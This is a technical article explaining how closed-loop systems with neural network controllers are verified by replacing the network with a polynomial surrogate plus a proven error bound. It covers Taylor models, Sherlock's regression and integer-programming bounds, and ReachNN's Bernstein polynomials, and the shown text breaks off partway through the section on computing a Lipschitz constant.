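# Replacing neural network controllers with polynomial surrogates to verify closed-loop control systems

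## The control loop, reachable sets, and why a polynomial helps

A neural network controller steers a physical system. At regular intervals it receives the system's measured state, such as a drone's position and speed, and returns a control input, such as motor thrust. Engineers obtain these networks by reinforcement learning, by imitating an existing controller, or by compressing a large lookup table. None of these methods guarantees that the resulting system stays safe. Closed-loop verification is the attempt to prove that it does for every starting state in a given set, not only for the simulated ones.

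Verification is difficult because the network's output changes the state of the physical system, and the new state is the network's next input. One family of methods deals with this by replacing the network with a polynomial, called a surrogate, on the states the system can currently occupy, and proving a bound on the resulting error. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) did this for networks built from ReLU units, which output max(z, 0). *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to networks with other activation functions, including mixtures of several kinds.

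### The sampled loop

The physical system, or plant, follows a differential equation

dx/dt = f(x, u),

where x is the state (a list of n numbers) and u is the control input. The controller is a function κ from states to inputs. A clock triggers it every δ units of time. At time jδ the controller reads the state x(jδ) and computes uⱼ = κ(x(jδ)), and the actuator then holds uⱼ constant until time (j+1)δ, when the next reading arrives. The stretch between two readings is one control step. During it the plant moves continuously while the network does nothing.

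Dutta and colleagues use an electromechanical benchmark, Tora, in which a DC motor turns a mass. Its four state variables follow dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 0.1 sin(x₃), dx₃/dt = x₄ and dx₄/dt = u. Their controller has 300 neurons in three hidden layers and acts once per unit of time.

Nearly all of this work assumes that the network computes its output instantly and that f is Lipschitz continuous in x, meaning that there is an upper limit on how fast f changes as x changes. Lipschitz continuity in x, together with continuity in u, ensures that a given state and a given held input lead to exactly one future path. Without outside disturbances, the initial state therefore determines the whole trajectory.

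Many authors instead describe the plant in discrete time, by a rule xⱼ₊₁ = F(xⱼ, uⱼ). This is simpler, but a proof about the rule does not by itself cover the continuous plant. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, state that extending the proof to the continuous plant requires adding a set that bounds the difference between the discretised step and the true solution, and enclosing the states that occur between samples. The second requirement is needed because a system that is safe at every sampling instant could still be unsafe between them.

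### Reachable sets and the safety question

The reachable set at time t contains every state the closed loop can be in at time t after starting in the initial set X₀. The system is safe if no reachable set, up to some time limit or for all time, intersects a given set of unsafe states. Simulation checks this for one initial state at a time, and X₀ usually contains infinitely many.

No algorithm can answer the question exactly in every case. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) proved this in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, even for a plant that only returns the network's output as the new state. Their proof uses the two-counter machine, a minimal computer whose program can add one to a counter, subtract one from it, or jump to another line if it is zero. They build a ReLU network with only six hidden layers that takes the line number and the two counters as its three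 inputs and outputs their next values. Running the control loop then runs the program, so deciding whether the loop ever reaches the program's last line means deciding whether the program halts, which is undecidable.

Replacing the network with a polynomial does not make reachability decidable. *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021) gives, for any Turing machine, a differential equation with a polynomial right-hand side that simulates it. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) explains that reachability is undecidable for a differential equation that simulates a universal Turing machine. The polynomial does make approximation easier, which is a more modest benefit.

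These constructions need unlimited time. With a fixed number of control steps, the exact reachable set still usually can't be written down, because the solution of a nonlinear differential equation seldom has a formula. A flowpipe is a set that contains all the states occurring during a short time interval. Iraky and Sogokon (2026), in *TERA*, note that exact flowpipes are computable only for some special classes of linear systems.

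An overapproximation, which is a larger set guaranteed to contain the reachable set, is enough to prove safety. If the overapproximation contains no unsafe states, neither does the reachable set. Similarly, if the whole overapproximation lies inside the goal set at some time, every trajectory is in the goal set at that time.

An overapproximation that avoids the unsafe set proves the system safe, but one that touches it doesn't prove the system unsafe, because the contact may come only from extra states that the computation added. Xie and Alanwar's pipeline therefore returns PROVEN or UNKNOWN and never "unsafe", and they stress that UNKNOWN carries no information about the system. In practice, the important difference between methods is how much they add to the true reachable set. A method that adds too much is still sound (its positive answers are true), but it rarely gives a positive answer.

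### What an interval loses

Alternating between two kinds of existing tool is a sound way to build such a computation, but it tends to fail quickly. One tool takes a set of states and returns an interval containing all the network's outputs on that set. The other takes a set of states and an interval of control inputs and returns a flowpipe for the plant.

A simple example shows why. The plant runs in discrete time, with next state x⁺ = 1.2x + u. Without control, the magnitude of x grows by 20% at every step. The controller is a one-neuron network, κ(x) = −tanh(x), and the current states fill the interval [0.4, 0.6], of width 0.2.

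The true next state is 1.2x − tanh(x), which increases with x, so the exact next set runs from its value at x = 0.4, roughly 0.100, to its value at x = 0.6, roughly 0.183. The set has shrunk to a width of about 0.083.

The interval method bounds the controller's output on [0.4, 0.6] between −0.537 and −0.380, and 1.2x between 0.48 and 0.72. Adding the two intervals gives [−0.057, 0.340], which has a width of 0.397. Reaching the lower end would require the plant to be at 0.4 while the controller reacted to 0.6. This can't happen, but the interval for u doesn't record which x produced which output, so the calculation has to allow for every pairing.

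The third calculation replaces tanh by its chord, the straight line through its values at 0.4 and 0.6, which is 0.7855x + 0.0657. Since tanh bends downward on this interval it lies above the chord, by at most about 0.0036. So the controller's output equals −0.7855x − 0.0657 + e, where e is some number in [−0.0036, 0]. Substituting this into the plant gives

x⁺ = 0.4145x − 0.0657 + e.

Only at this point does the calculation turn to intervals, and the result is [0.096, 0.183].

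| Calculation | Next set | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | [0.100, 0.183] | 0.083 |
| Interval for the controller's output | [−0.057, 0.340] | 0.397 |
| Chord plus error | [0.096, 0.183] | 0.087 |

The slopes explain the gap. On this set, the plant term has slope 1.2 and the controller has a slope of about −0.79. In the real loop they partly cancel, leaving about 0.41, so the set shrinks to less than half its width. An interval calculation can only add the sizes of the two effects, which gives about 1.99, so the set nearly doubles in width. The controller is meant to produce that cancellation, but the interval method counts its effect as additional uncertainty. After a second step, the interval result has widened to about 0.86 while the exact set has shrunk to about 0.018, so the interval method makes a contracting loop look unstable.

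Cutting [0.4, 0.6] into smaller pieces and treating each separately helps, but slowly. Matching the chord's accuracy takes 87 pieces, and in a system with six state variables, 87 pieces per variable would mean more than 4 × 10¹¹ boxes. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar problem with NNV, a tool that combines output ranges for the network with a set-based analysis of the plant. On a six-variable attitude control problem, NNV split the state space extensively and ran out of memory after 25 steps. The chord also improves faster than the interval method as the pieces shrink, since halving the width of the set cuts the chord's error by a factor of about four and the interval method's excess by a factor of only two.

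Plotting the pairs (x, u) in a plane shows the same loss. The true pairs lie on a curve. The interval method encloses that curve in a rectangle 0.2 wide and 0.157 high, whereas the chord method encloses it in a sloping strip 0.0036 thick. This kind of error, which comes from repeatedly enclosing a set in a simpler shape, is called the wrapping effect. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) illustrates it with a rotation by 45 degrees. A square with sides parallel to the axes becomes a diamond, and the smallest upright box around the diamond has twice its area. The next step starts from that box, so the computation then includes states that the system never visits.

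Neher and colleagues distinguish this from the dependency problem, which arises when a variable occurs more than once in an expression. For x between 1 and 2, the expression x/(1 + x) ranges from 1/2 to 2/3. Interval arithmetic divides [1, 2] by [2, 3] and returns [1/3, 1], because it treats the two occurrences of x as independent. A control loop contains many such repetitions, because the state enters f both directly and through κ.

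The effect on real benchmarks is large. On Tora, Dutta and colleagues started from a box only 0.01 wide in each variable. Their flowpipe tool gave a usable enclosure for 2 control steps when it used output ranges from the network, and for more than 20 when it used a polynomial and an error interval instead. Huang and colleagues report in ReachNN that on a plant with two state variables, the interval flowpipes grew uncontrollably within 25 steps, while the polynomial version proved that the system reaches its goal. Both groups compared their own method with a plain alternative, so the exact ratios deserve some caution, but the mechanism is the same as in the tanh example, and there is no reason to think the effect is an artefact.

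Interval methods can also capture the interaction between plant and controller. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Efficient interaction-aware interval analysis of neural network feedback loops*, build such methods from bounds on the plant's derivatives. A similar but simple calculation works on the tanh loop. The derivative of 1.2x − tanh(x) is at most 0.489 on [0.4, 0.6], so the next set lies within 0.049 of the next state of the midpoint, which gives a width of 0.098. That is slightly wider than the chord's bound and about a quarter of the width of the naive interval. To give tight bounds, a method has to preserve the link between x and u. Polynomials are one way to do this, and they can follow a curved dependence as well as a straight one.

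### Taylor models

The chord with its error interval is a simple Taylor model. A Taylor model is a pair (p, I), where p is a polynomial on a box D and I is an interval called the remainder. It encloses a function g on D if g(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in D. Martin Berz and his group began developing the arithmetic for Taylor models in the 1990s, originally to obtain guaranteed solutions of differential equations.

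Suppose (p, I) encloses g and (q, J) encloses h, both on the same box. The sum g + h then has the Taylor model

(p + q, I + J).

In the tanh loop, the plant term is (1.2x, [0, 0]) and the controller is (−0.7855x − 0.0657, [−0.0036, 0]), so their sum is (0.4145x − 0.0657, [−0.0036, 0]). The cancellation between plant and controller is computed exactly in the coefficients, and the interval part does not affect it.

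Multiplication needs more care, because the product of two polynomials has a higher degree than either. If the user caps the degree at k, let r be the part of pq with degree above k, and write B(p) for an interval that contains all values of p on D. The product gh then has the Taylor model

(pq − r, I·B(q) + B(p)·J + I·J + B(r)).

The first three terms of the remainder come from multiplying out (p + I)(q + J), and the last accounts for the discarded part of the polynomial.

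Products like this occur whenever the plant multiplies the input by a state, as in the two-variable ReachNN example, where dx₂/dt = u·x₂² − x₁. A small example is x·κ(x) on [0.4, 0.6], with the chord in place of κ. If the cap is degree two, nothing is discarded, and the remainder is [−0.0036, 0] multiplied by values of x up to 0.6, or about [−0.0022, 0]. If the cap is degree one, the term −0.7855x² has to go into the remainder, and its values there span a width of 0.157. Writing x as 0.5 + s, with s between −0.1 and 0.1, leaves only −0.7855s² to discard, which never exceeds 0.0079 in size. Taylor model software uses centred variables of this kind.

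Composition, which means inserting one Taylor model into another, uses the same operations. However, the outer model's error bound is guaranteed only on the domain for which it was computed, so the inner model's values must stay within that domain. Neher and colleagues take the models 1 + x + x²/2 + [−0.112, 0.112] for eˣ and 1 − x²/2 + [0, 0.010] for cos x, both valid for x between −ln 2 and ln 2, or about ±0.69. Inserting the second into the first gives 5/2 − x² + [−0.161, 0.162], which is meant to enclose e^(cos x). At x = 0 this interval runs from 2.339 to 2.662 and misses the true value, e ≈ 2.718. Each operation was correct, but cos x reaches 1, and the remainder for the exponential was established only up to 0.69. Recomputing that remainder on [−1, 1] raises it to ±0.454 and gives 5/2 − x² + [−0.503, 0.504], which does contain e at x = 0.

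On a computer, the coefficients are floating-point numbers, so the remainder must also cover rounding errors. Adding x and 0.3333x with four-digit arithmetic gives 1.333x plus a small interval, and a sound implementation includes that interval in the remainder.

Sums, products and compositions of polynomials are polynomials, and so are their integrals, which flowpipe construction for a differential equation relies on. A polynomial surrogate therefore fits into a polynomial enclosure of the plant without a change of format. The polynomial's variables can be the coordinates of the initial state. In Huang and colleagues' POLAR, the flowpipe for a later control step is a function of the initial state x₀, and they prove that for each x₀ it contains the state reached from that x₀. This is stronger than containing the reachable set as a whole, because the link between states and inputs can be preserved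 from one control step to the next.

Converting a set to another format can break the link again. JuliaReach, a flowpipe tool, loses dependencies when it encloses Taylor models in zonotopes (symmetric polytopes formed by adding line segments), according to *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022). Polynomial zonotopes, the images of a box under a polynomial map, avoid this loss. Xie and Alanwar point out that with this representation, the dynamics of a discrete-time polynomial system need no approximation, since a polynomial map takes one polynomial zonotope exactly to another. They also show that no polynomial zonotope of any degree equals the graph of a sigmoid over an interval. A sigmoid network therefore always needs an outer approximation, and a polynomial plus an error set is the natural form for it.

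The polynomial in a Taylor model need not come from a Taylor expansion. A Taylor expansion is most accurate at one point, while verification needs accuracy across a whole set. Xie and Alanwar compare Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials of degree 10 on the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1. The Taylor enclosure around zero is about 3 × 10⁷ times wider than the true range. The Chebyshev polynomial, which approximates the function over the whole interval, gives an enclosure 1.3 times the true width. A plain Taylor expansion also can't be used at the kinks in ReLU networks, because no derivative exists there.

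Flowpipe tools such as Flow*, CORA and JuliaReach already accept polynomial plants and many other smooth ones, such as those with sin(x) terms, so a verifier can reuse these tools by replacing the network with a polynomial and a remainder interval. Iraky and Sogokon's TERA, a recent open-source Python framework, does not yet handle neural network controllers, but support for them is a longer-term aim. However, a polynomial of degree 4 in 12 variables can have 1,820 coefficients, and the remainders can grow from one control step to the next until they dominate the polynomial.

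### The inclusion condition

Everything so far has taken for granted that the polynomial and its interval really do enclose the network. Written out, with D as the domain of validity, the requirement is

κ(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in D.

When the network has several outputs, each has its own polynomial and its own interval. In Huang and colleagues' ReachNN the interval is symmetric, [−ε, ε], so the condition is that p stays within ε of the network everywhere on D.

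This condition implies that the surrogate loop contains every behaviour of the original. Suppose the true state xⱼ at the start of control step j lies in a computed set X̂ⱼ inside D. By the condition, the error e = κ(xⱼ) − p(xⱼ) belongs to I. The real controller sends the plant κ(xⱼ) = p(xⱼ) + e, which is also what the surrogate sends if a disturbance adds e to its output. Both loops then have the same starting state, held input and differential equation. The equation has only one solution, so both follow the same path until the next reading.

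The e that the real network produces is unknown, so the verification follows the surrogate from every state in X̂ⱼ under every disturbance in I. These paths include the real one, so the next computed set X̂ⱼ₊₁ contains the next real state. Since the first computed set contains all of X₀, the argument repeats for any number of steps, provided that the inclusion condition holds on each new set. Huang and colleagues prove this for the sampled loop in ReachNN, and Xie and Alanwar give a short proof of the discrete-time version.

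The argument does not depend on how well the polynomial approximates the network. Setting p = 0 and letting I be the network's full output range satisfies the condition, and it reproduces the interval method with all its faults. A better polynomial shrinks I and so reduces the number of invented behaviours. The containment is one-way because the surrogate loop can pair any state with any error in I, whereas the real network has one particular error at each state. An unsafe path in the surrogate loop may therefore not exist in the real one.

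The controller sets its input once per control step and holds it for the whole step, so the error e is a single unknown constant during that step. In POLAR, Huang and colleagues express this by treating u as an extra state variable that starts in the computed input set and has du/dt = 0. Letting the error vary freely during the step would still be sound, but the analysis would then include paths that a held input cannot produce.

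The argument fails if X̂ⱼ extends outside D, even slightly. At a state outside D the true error may lie outside I, and the computed path can then miss the real one, just as the enclosure of e raised to the power cos x missed e. The verifier therefore usually computes X̂ⱼ first, then chooses a box D around it, and only then fits p (by regression on samples of the network, for instance) and establishes I. Fitting p is easy. Dutta and colleagues identify the error interval as the key technical challenge, since it has to cover the worst state in D, not just the worst state found by a search.

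## Fitting a polynomial to samples and bounding its error by integer programming

For ReLU networks, Dutta and colleagues compute a new polynomial p and error interval I at every control step. They use Flow* for the plant and a program called Sherlock to fit p and bound its error on a box D around the current states.

Flow* supplies those states as a Taylor model. Substituting it into p and adding I gives a Taylor model of the control input, which Flow* uses to integrate the plant up to the next reading.

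The box D is used only to compute I. The substitution uses the Taylor model itself, so it preserves the dependence of the input on the state. Using a box makes I somewhat wider than necessary, since it also has to cover corners of D that the system can't reach.

Approximating a ReLU network with a polynomial lets a verifier avoid analyzing each of the network's linear regions separately. That analysis is possible in principle because the network is piecewise linear, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and the verifier would have to split flowpipes along the boundaries between regions, which reduces precision.

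### Fitting the polynomial

Sherlock draws sample states x₁, …, x_K from D and evaluates the network at each of them. It then chooses the coefficients c of a polynomial of total degree at most d so as to minimise

Σᵢ (κ(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ))² + γ‖c‖².

The sum alone is ordinary least squares. Although p is nonlinear in x, it is linear in its coefficients, so any linear algebra package can solve the problem. The added term γ‖c‖², a ridge penalty, keeps the coefficients small. Dutta and colleagues included it because plain least squares often gave large coefficients, which made the later error computation slow.

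They also fit one degree at a time. They start with a linear function, then fit a purely quadratic function to the residual, which is the difference between the network's output and the linear function. They continue with higher degrees until the largest residual at the samples is within a tolerance. If the network is almost linear on D, the surrogate will be too.

A network with a single neuron, κ(x) = max(x, 0), makes a convenient example. On the domain [−1, 1], with samples at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 and no ridge penalty, the best quadratic is

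p(x) = 0.0857 + 0.5x + 0.4286x².

The error κ(x) − p(x) ranges over [−0.0857, 0.0601]. At the samples it is at most 0.0571, because its maximum lies between them, at x ≈ ±0.583.

### Replacing the polynomial with linear pieces

The direct way to bound the error is to maximise and minimise κ(x) − p(x) over D. Each ReLU unit adds an on/off decision and p adds products of variables, so the problem is a mixed-integer nonlinear program. Dutta and colleagues found such programs much too large for the solvers available to them, even for tiny networks.

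Without the products, the problem would be a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), and MILP solvers are far stronger. The method therefore replaces p with a piecewise linear function f that stays within a chosen tolerance η of p everywhere on D, and compares the network with f instead. The pieces of f depend on the polynomial, not on the network's linear regions.

The algorithm finds the pieces by growing boxes:

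1. Pick a point in the part of D that no piece covers yet, and take the tangent plane of p at that point.
2. Place a small box of width h around the point, and compute a guaranteed range for the difference between p and the tangent plane on it. This range has to lie within [−η, η].
3. Push one face of the box outward by h and compute the range again. If the range breaks the tolerance, or the box leaves the uncovered part of D, undo the push and drop that direction.
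4. When no direction is left, store the box with its tangent plane as one piece, and return to step 1 until the pieces cover D.

Step 2 succeeds whenever h is small enough. At the chosen point, the polynomial and its tangent plane have the same value and slope, so at a distance r from the point they differ by at most ½mr², where m is the largest curvature of p on D. Dutta and colleagues show that h = √(2η/(mn)) suffices for n state variables. In practice, they let the user set h and η, and the program raises η if the first box fails. Pieces from earlier rounds stay valid because they meet a stricter tolerance.

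The number of boxes would grow exponentially with the number of state variables, but the low degree of p makes it possible to work with two variables at a time. A monomial of degree 2 contains at most two different variables, so a quadratic is a sum of polynomials in at most two variables each, and every summand can have its own pieces. Each of the J summands gets a tolerance of η/J. With 17 variables and ten cells per axis, a grid over all the variables has 10¹⁷ cells, while separate grids for the 136 pairs of variables have 13,600 cells in total.

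In the one-neuron example, four boxes of width 0.5 with tangents at their midpoints give η = 0.4286 × 0.25² ≈ 0.0268.

### The integer program

ReLU networks suit this approach because each unit has only two modes and both are linear. Let v be the weighted sum that enters a unit and r its output, so that r = max(v, 0). Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the unit by four linear inequalities and one variable t that can only be 0 or 1:

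r ≥ v,  r ≤ v + Mt,  r ≥ 0,  r ≤ M(1 − t).

If t = 0, the inequalities force r = v, which is possible only when v is not negative. If t = 1, they force r = 0, which is possible only when v is not positive. M is a constant larger than |v| for every v that can occur on D, and a suitable value can be computed from the weights and the input box. If M is too small, the inequalities exclude some of the network's real behaviour, and the resulting error bound could be wrong.

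This description is exact for ReLU units. A tanh or sigmoid unit has no linear modes, so the verifier would have to approximate its curve with linear pieces and also account for the error of that approximation.

The pieces of f need a similar encoding. Let D be the box [a, b], and let piece i be the function cᵢ·x + dᵢ on the box [aᵢ, bᵢ]. Each piece gets a 0/1 variable ℓᵢ, and z stands for the value of f:

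ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … = 1

aᵢℓᵢ + a(1 − ℓᵢ) ≤ x ≤ bᵢℓᵢ + b(1 − ℓᵢ)

cᵢ·x + dᵢ − 2M(1 − ℓᵢ) ≤ z ≤ cᵢ·x + dᵢ + 2M(1 − ℓᵢ)

M is now a constant that bounds the values of f and of every linear function cᵢ·x + dᵢ on D. The top line selects exactly one piece. For that piece, the other two lines require x to lie in its box and z to equal its linear function. For all other pieces, they hold automatically. Where two boxes share a face, z may take the value of either piece's linear function, which can loosen the error bound but not invalidate it.

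The solver now maximises and minimises y − z, where y is the network's output and both encodings share the same x. If the result is the interval [α, β], then the error κ(x) − p(x) lies in

[α − η, β + η]

for every x in D.

With four pieces, the gap between the network and the pieces in the one-neuron example lies in [−0.0589, 0.0839], so the error lies in [−0.0857, 0.1107]. The true range of the error is [−0.0857, 0.0601]. Using eight pieces reduces η to 0.0067 and narrows the error interval to [−0.0857, 0.0705]. A tighter bound therefore requires more 0/1 variables, and the time to solve a MILP grows exponentially with their number in the worst case.

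Sherlock's search method, which the 2017 paper introduced for plain output ranges, reduces the MILP solver's work. To find a maximum, it starts at a sample and climbs along the gradient, which takes little compute. When it can't climb any further, the MILP solver checks whether any x in D reaches a value at least 0.001 higher. If one does, the climb resumes from that x. Otherwise, the current value plus 0.001 is a proven upper bound that exceeds the true maximum by at most 0.001.

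Run times vary widely, and the number of neurons alone is a poor guide to how long the error bound will take to compute. In the 2017 experiments on random networks with ten inputs and five layers of 50 neurons, the search finished within 20 minutes on 99 of 100 networks when about 5% of the weights were nonzero, but on none when half were nonzero. A trained network with two inputs and six layers of 250 neurons took less than ten minutes.

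### Results on TORA

For Tora, Dutta and colleagues report one surrogate in full. The initial set is a box 0.1 wide in each variable, with x₁ in [0.6, 0.7], x₂ in [−0.7, −0.6], x₃ in [−0.4, −0.3] and x₄ in [0.5, 0.6]. On this domain, regression gave

p(x) = 0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄ + quadratic terms,

with an error bound of 0.0178211. The ten quadratic coefficients are all smaller than 0.00072. Together those terms contribute at most about 0.0011 on the box, so the surrogate is practically linear. Its linear part varies by about 0.43 over the box, all of which an interval method would treat as uncertainty. The polynomial leaves an error interval 0.036 wide, less than a tenth of that.

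This explains why the interval combination lasted only 2 control steps on the smaller initial box, compared with more than 20 for the polynomial. Chen (2022), one of the method's developers, adds in the lecture *Functional Overapproximation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems* that neither tool caused the failure, since Sherlock computed the exact output range at each step and Flow* handled the differential equation well.

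Tora remains a standard test. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, which covers this year's round of an annual verification competition, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) use the 0.1-wide initial set and require all states to stay within [−2, 2] for 20 seconds. Sherlock is not among the four competing tools, but one of them, CROWN-Reach, also bounds the network's output by functions of the state, in this case linear ones, and passes the result to Flow*. For the benchmark's ReLU network, the control input is the network's output minus 10.

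### Ten benchmarks and a quadrotor

Dutta and colleagues tested ten systems, using a degree-2 polynomial for each. The networks imitate a model predictive controller, which plans by optimising over predicted trajectories. Each system includes a small time-varying disturbance. The error column gives the largest bound over the run.

| Benchmark | States | Neurons (hidden layers) | Control steps | Largest error bound | Time (s) |
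|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 56 (5) | 30 | 0.66 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 156 (6) | 50 | 0.2 | 46.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 56 (5) | 100 | 0.0189 | 40.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 156 (6) | 50 | 0.037 | 21.8 |
| 5 | 3 | 156 (6) | 50 | 0.000068 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 106 (5) | 50 | 0.027 | 15.3 |
| 7 | 3 | 500 (2) | 20 | 0.012 | 57.4 |
| 8 | 4 | 106 (5) | 25 | 0.06 | 13.1 |
| 9 (Tora) | 4 | 300 (3) | 20 | 0.068 | 36.7 |
| 10 (car) | 4 | 500 (1) | 50 | 0.02 | 1081 |

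The interval combination of Flow* and Sherlock succeeded on none of the ten. The stated goal was to keep every state variable within [−2, 2], but this can't apply to the car, which starts at x₁ = 9.5. In *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) instead required the car to reach a small box around the origin within 10 seconds in the first round of the competition.

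The error bounds differ by a factor of almost 10,000, and the largest did not prevent a proof. In benchmark 1, the input acts through dx₂/dt = u and the controller holds it for 0.2 seconds, so an error of 0.66 shifts x₂ by at most 0.13 before the next reading. The effect of an error depends on how long the controller holds its input and how strongly the plant reacts to it, so the error bound alone is not enough to judge a surrogate.

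Regression took at most 3% of the time, and building the linear pieces took at most 7%. The integer programs took most of the time on benchmarks 4, 7 and 9, reaching 93% on benchmark 7. Flow* took most of the time on the other seven, including 98% of the 1,081 seconds spent on the car benchmark.

In the 2019 competition, Sherlock again proved Tora safe for 20 seconds, with a largest error of 0.06 and a run time of 19.2 seconds. On benchmark 7 the error was 0.09, well above the 0.012 in the original experiments, although the run covered only 2 seconds.

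NNV, which Huang and colleagues also count among the output-range tools, produced reachable sets for 20 control steps on Tora. On benchmark 7, it ran out of memory no matter how few steps its developers requested. So output ranges don't fail on every one of these systems, and the interval combination failed on all ten partly because a single interval is so crude.

The largest test was a quadrotor with 17 state variables over a 10-second horizon, where the error of the piecewise linear approximations stayed below 0.00018. The initial set was very small, with nine variables starting in intervals 0.01 wide and the other eight at exact values. The network's output entered only the equation for vertical velocity, while fixed linear feedback terms stabilised the rotation. The experiment shows that the computation is feasible with 17 states, but it covers a very small part of the conditions in which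 a quadrotor flies. Covering a box 0.1 wide in each of the nine variables with boxes of this size would take 10⁹ runs.

### Choosing the degree, the samples and the domain

A polynomial of degree d in n variables has (n+d)!/(n!·d!) coefficients. At degree 2, that is 15 coefficients for four states and 171 for 17 states. At degree 4, 17 states require 5,985. A higher degree also puts more variables into each summand when the algorithm splits the polynomial, which increases the number of linear pieces.

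Raising the polynomial's degree improves accuracy rather little on a ReLU network. No polynomial fits a kink exactly, and the best polynomial of degree d approximates |x| on [−1, 1] with an error of roughly 0.28/d, so doubling the degree only about halves the error at a kink. Halving the width of a domain centred on the kink also halves the error, without adding coefficients, and if the smaller domain excludes the kink, that kink causes no error. This favours low-degree polynomials on small domains. For an adaptive cruise controller in the 2019 competition, a linear surrogate with an error of 0.12 was enough.

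The number of samples doesn't affect soundness, because the integer program covers all of D however p was obtained. Too few samples only give a poor fit and a wide error interval. Without the ridge penalty, the fit isn't unique unless there are at least as many samples as coefficients.

Least squares minimises the average squared error, but the verification depends on the largest error, and more samples don't remove this mismatch. In the one-neuron example, the error range of the fitted quadratic is 0.146 wide, compared with 0.125 for the quadratic with the smallest possible worst-case error, 0.0625 + 0.5x + 0.5x². The least-squares range is about a sixth wider, which seems acceptable for a fit that takes so little computation.

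The user controls the domain D only indirectly, since D must contain every state the system might occupy at that moment. Dutta and colleagues name large initial sets as a main limitation, because they lead to either large errors or high-degree polynomials. The other limitation they name is trajectories that spread apart before they converge, as happens with the quadrotor. The computed set then grows, which widens the next error interval, and the wider interval makes the set grow further.

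Splitting the initial set into parts and verifying each one separately helps in both cases. This takes little computation if only one variable has a wide range. In the cruise control problem, Sherlock needed less than 4 seconds for one twentieth of the lead car's range of starting positions, and similar runs can cover the rest. The number of parts multiplies when many variables have wide ranges, and the authors warn that subdivision becomes computationally demanding for large models.

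When the computed set contains an unsafe state, Dutta, Chen and colleagues (*Demo Abstract*, 2019) use gradient descent from random starting points to search for an actual trajectory that violates the requirement. They add any such trajectory to the training data, retrain the network and verify it again.

In his lecture, Chen lists two further drawbacks: the activation functions have to be ReLU, and in the worst case there are too many linear pieces or the integer programs are too hard to solve. Sherlock is fast on the networks it can handle. On six ReLU controllers in Chen's comparison that both tools verified, Sherlock took between 3 and 139 seconds, and ReachNN took between 128 and 7,842. The comparison has no Sherlock results for the sigmoid, tanh and mixed networks.

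## Bernstein polynomials and error bounds from the Lipschitz constant

Unlike Sherlock, ReachNN doesn't need units with linear modes. To bound the error, Huang and colleagues evaluate the network at chosen states and combine the results with its Lipschitz constant, a number L such that

|κ(x) − κ(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖

for all states x and y in the domain D, where ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length. Once the verifier knows the network's output at one state, this inequality limits the output at every state nearby. Networks made of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units, in any mixture, all have such a constant.

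Like Sherlock, ReachNN takes D to be a box around the current states, builds a new polynomial p on D at every control step, and uses Flow* to compute the states the plant can reach.

### The Bernstein polynomial on a box

Suppose the network reads n state variables and D is a box in which xⱼ runs from lⱼ to lⱼ + wⱼ. The user picks a degree dⱼ for each variable. ReachNN divides side j of the box into dⱼ equal parts, which gives a grid, and evaluates the network at every grid point. With sⱼ = (xⱼ − lⱼ)/wⱼ as the rescaled variable, which runs from 0 to 1, the polynomial is

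p(x) = Σₖ κ(gₖ) · Πⱼ C(dⱼ, kⱼ) · sⱼ^kⱼ · (1 − sⱼ)^(dⱼ − kⱼ).

The sum runs over all lists k = (k₁, …, kₙ) of whole numbers with 0 ≤ kⱼ ≤ dⱼ. The grid point gₖ has coordinates lⱼ + kⱼwⱼ/dⱼ, and C(d, k) is the binomial coefficient.

With one variable and degree 1, the grid consists of the two endpoints and p is the chord between them. The straight line that replaced tanh on [0.4, 0.6] was therefore a Bernstein polynomial. For the one-neuron network max(x, 0) on [−1, 1], degree 2 uses the outputs 0, 0 and 1 at the states −1, 0 and 1, and the result is

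p(x) = 0.25 + 0.5x + 0.25x².

The error κ(x) − p(x) lies in [−0.25, 0], a wider range than the least-squares quadratic's [−0.0857, 0.0601].

Bernstein polynomials are generally not very accurate for their degree. On [−1, 1], the degree-d Bernstein polynomial of |x| has an error of roughly 0.8/√d, compared with about 0.28/d for the best polynomial of that degree. At degree 10, these errors are about 0.25 and 0.028. For smooth functions, the Bernstein error shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/d, but additional smoothness does not improve this rate. Güntürk and Li (2021), in *Approximation of functions with one-bit neural networks*, avoid this limit by applying the Bernstein construction repeatedly, which ReachNN does not do.

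Constructing p requires no fitting. Its value p(x) is a weighted average of the network's outputs at the grid points, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, so it lies between the smallest and largest of those outputs. If κ is continuous, p converges to it uniformly on the box as the degrees grow.

The number of grid points is the product of (dⱼ + 1) over all the variables. With degree 3 in each variable, two state variables need 16 points and four need 256. For the 17-state quadrotor that Dutta and colleagues analysed, even degree 1 in each variable would give 131,072 coefficients, whereas their quadratic polynomial has 171.

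### Computing the Lipschitz constant

ReachNN needs a proven upper bound L on how fast the network's output changes with its input. An estimate from samples could be too small, which can make the error bound wrong.

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant and applies the activation function. The matrix scales the distance between two inputs by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖. The activation function then scales it by at most its maximum slope, which is 1 for ReLU and tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. The product of these factors over all layers is a valid Lipschitz constant L for the network.

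Huang and colleagues tighten this by using the box D. Their algorithm goes through the layers in order:

1. From the intervals that contain the previous layer's outputs, compute an interval for the weighted sum entering each unit. For the first layer, start from D.
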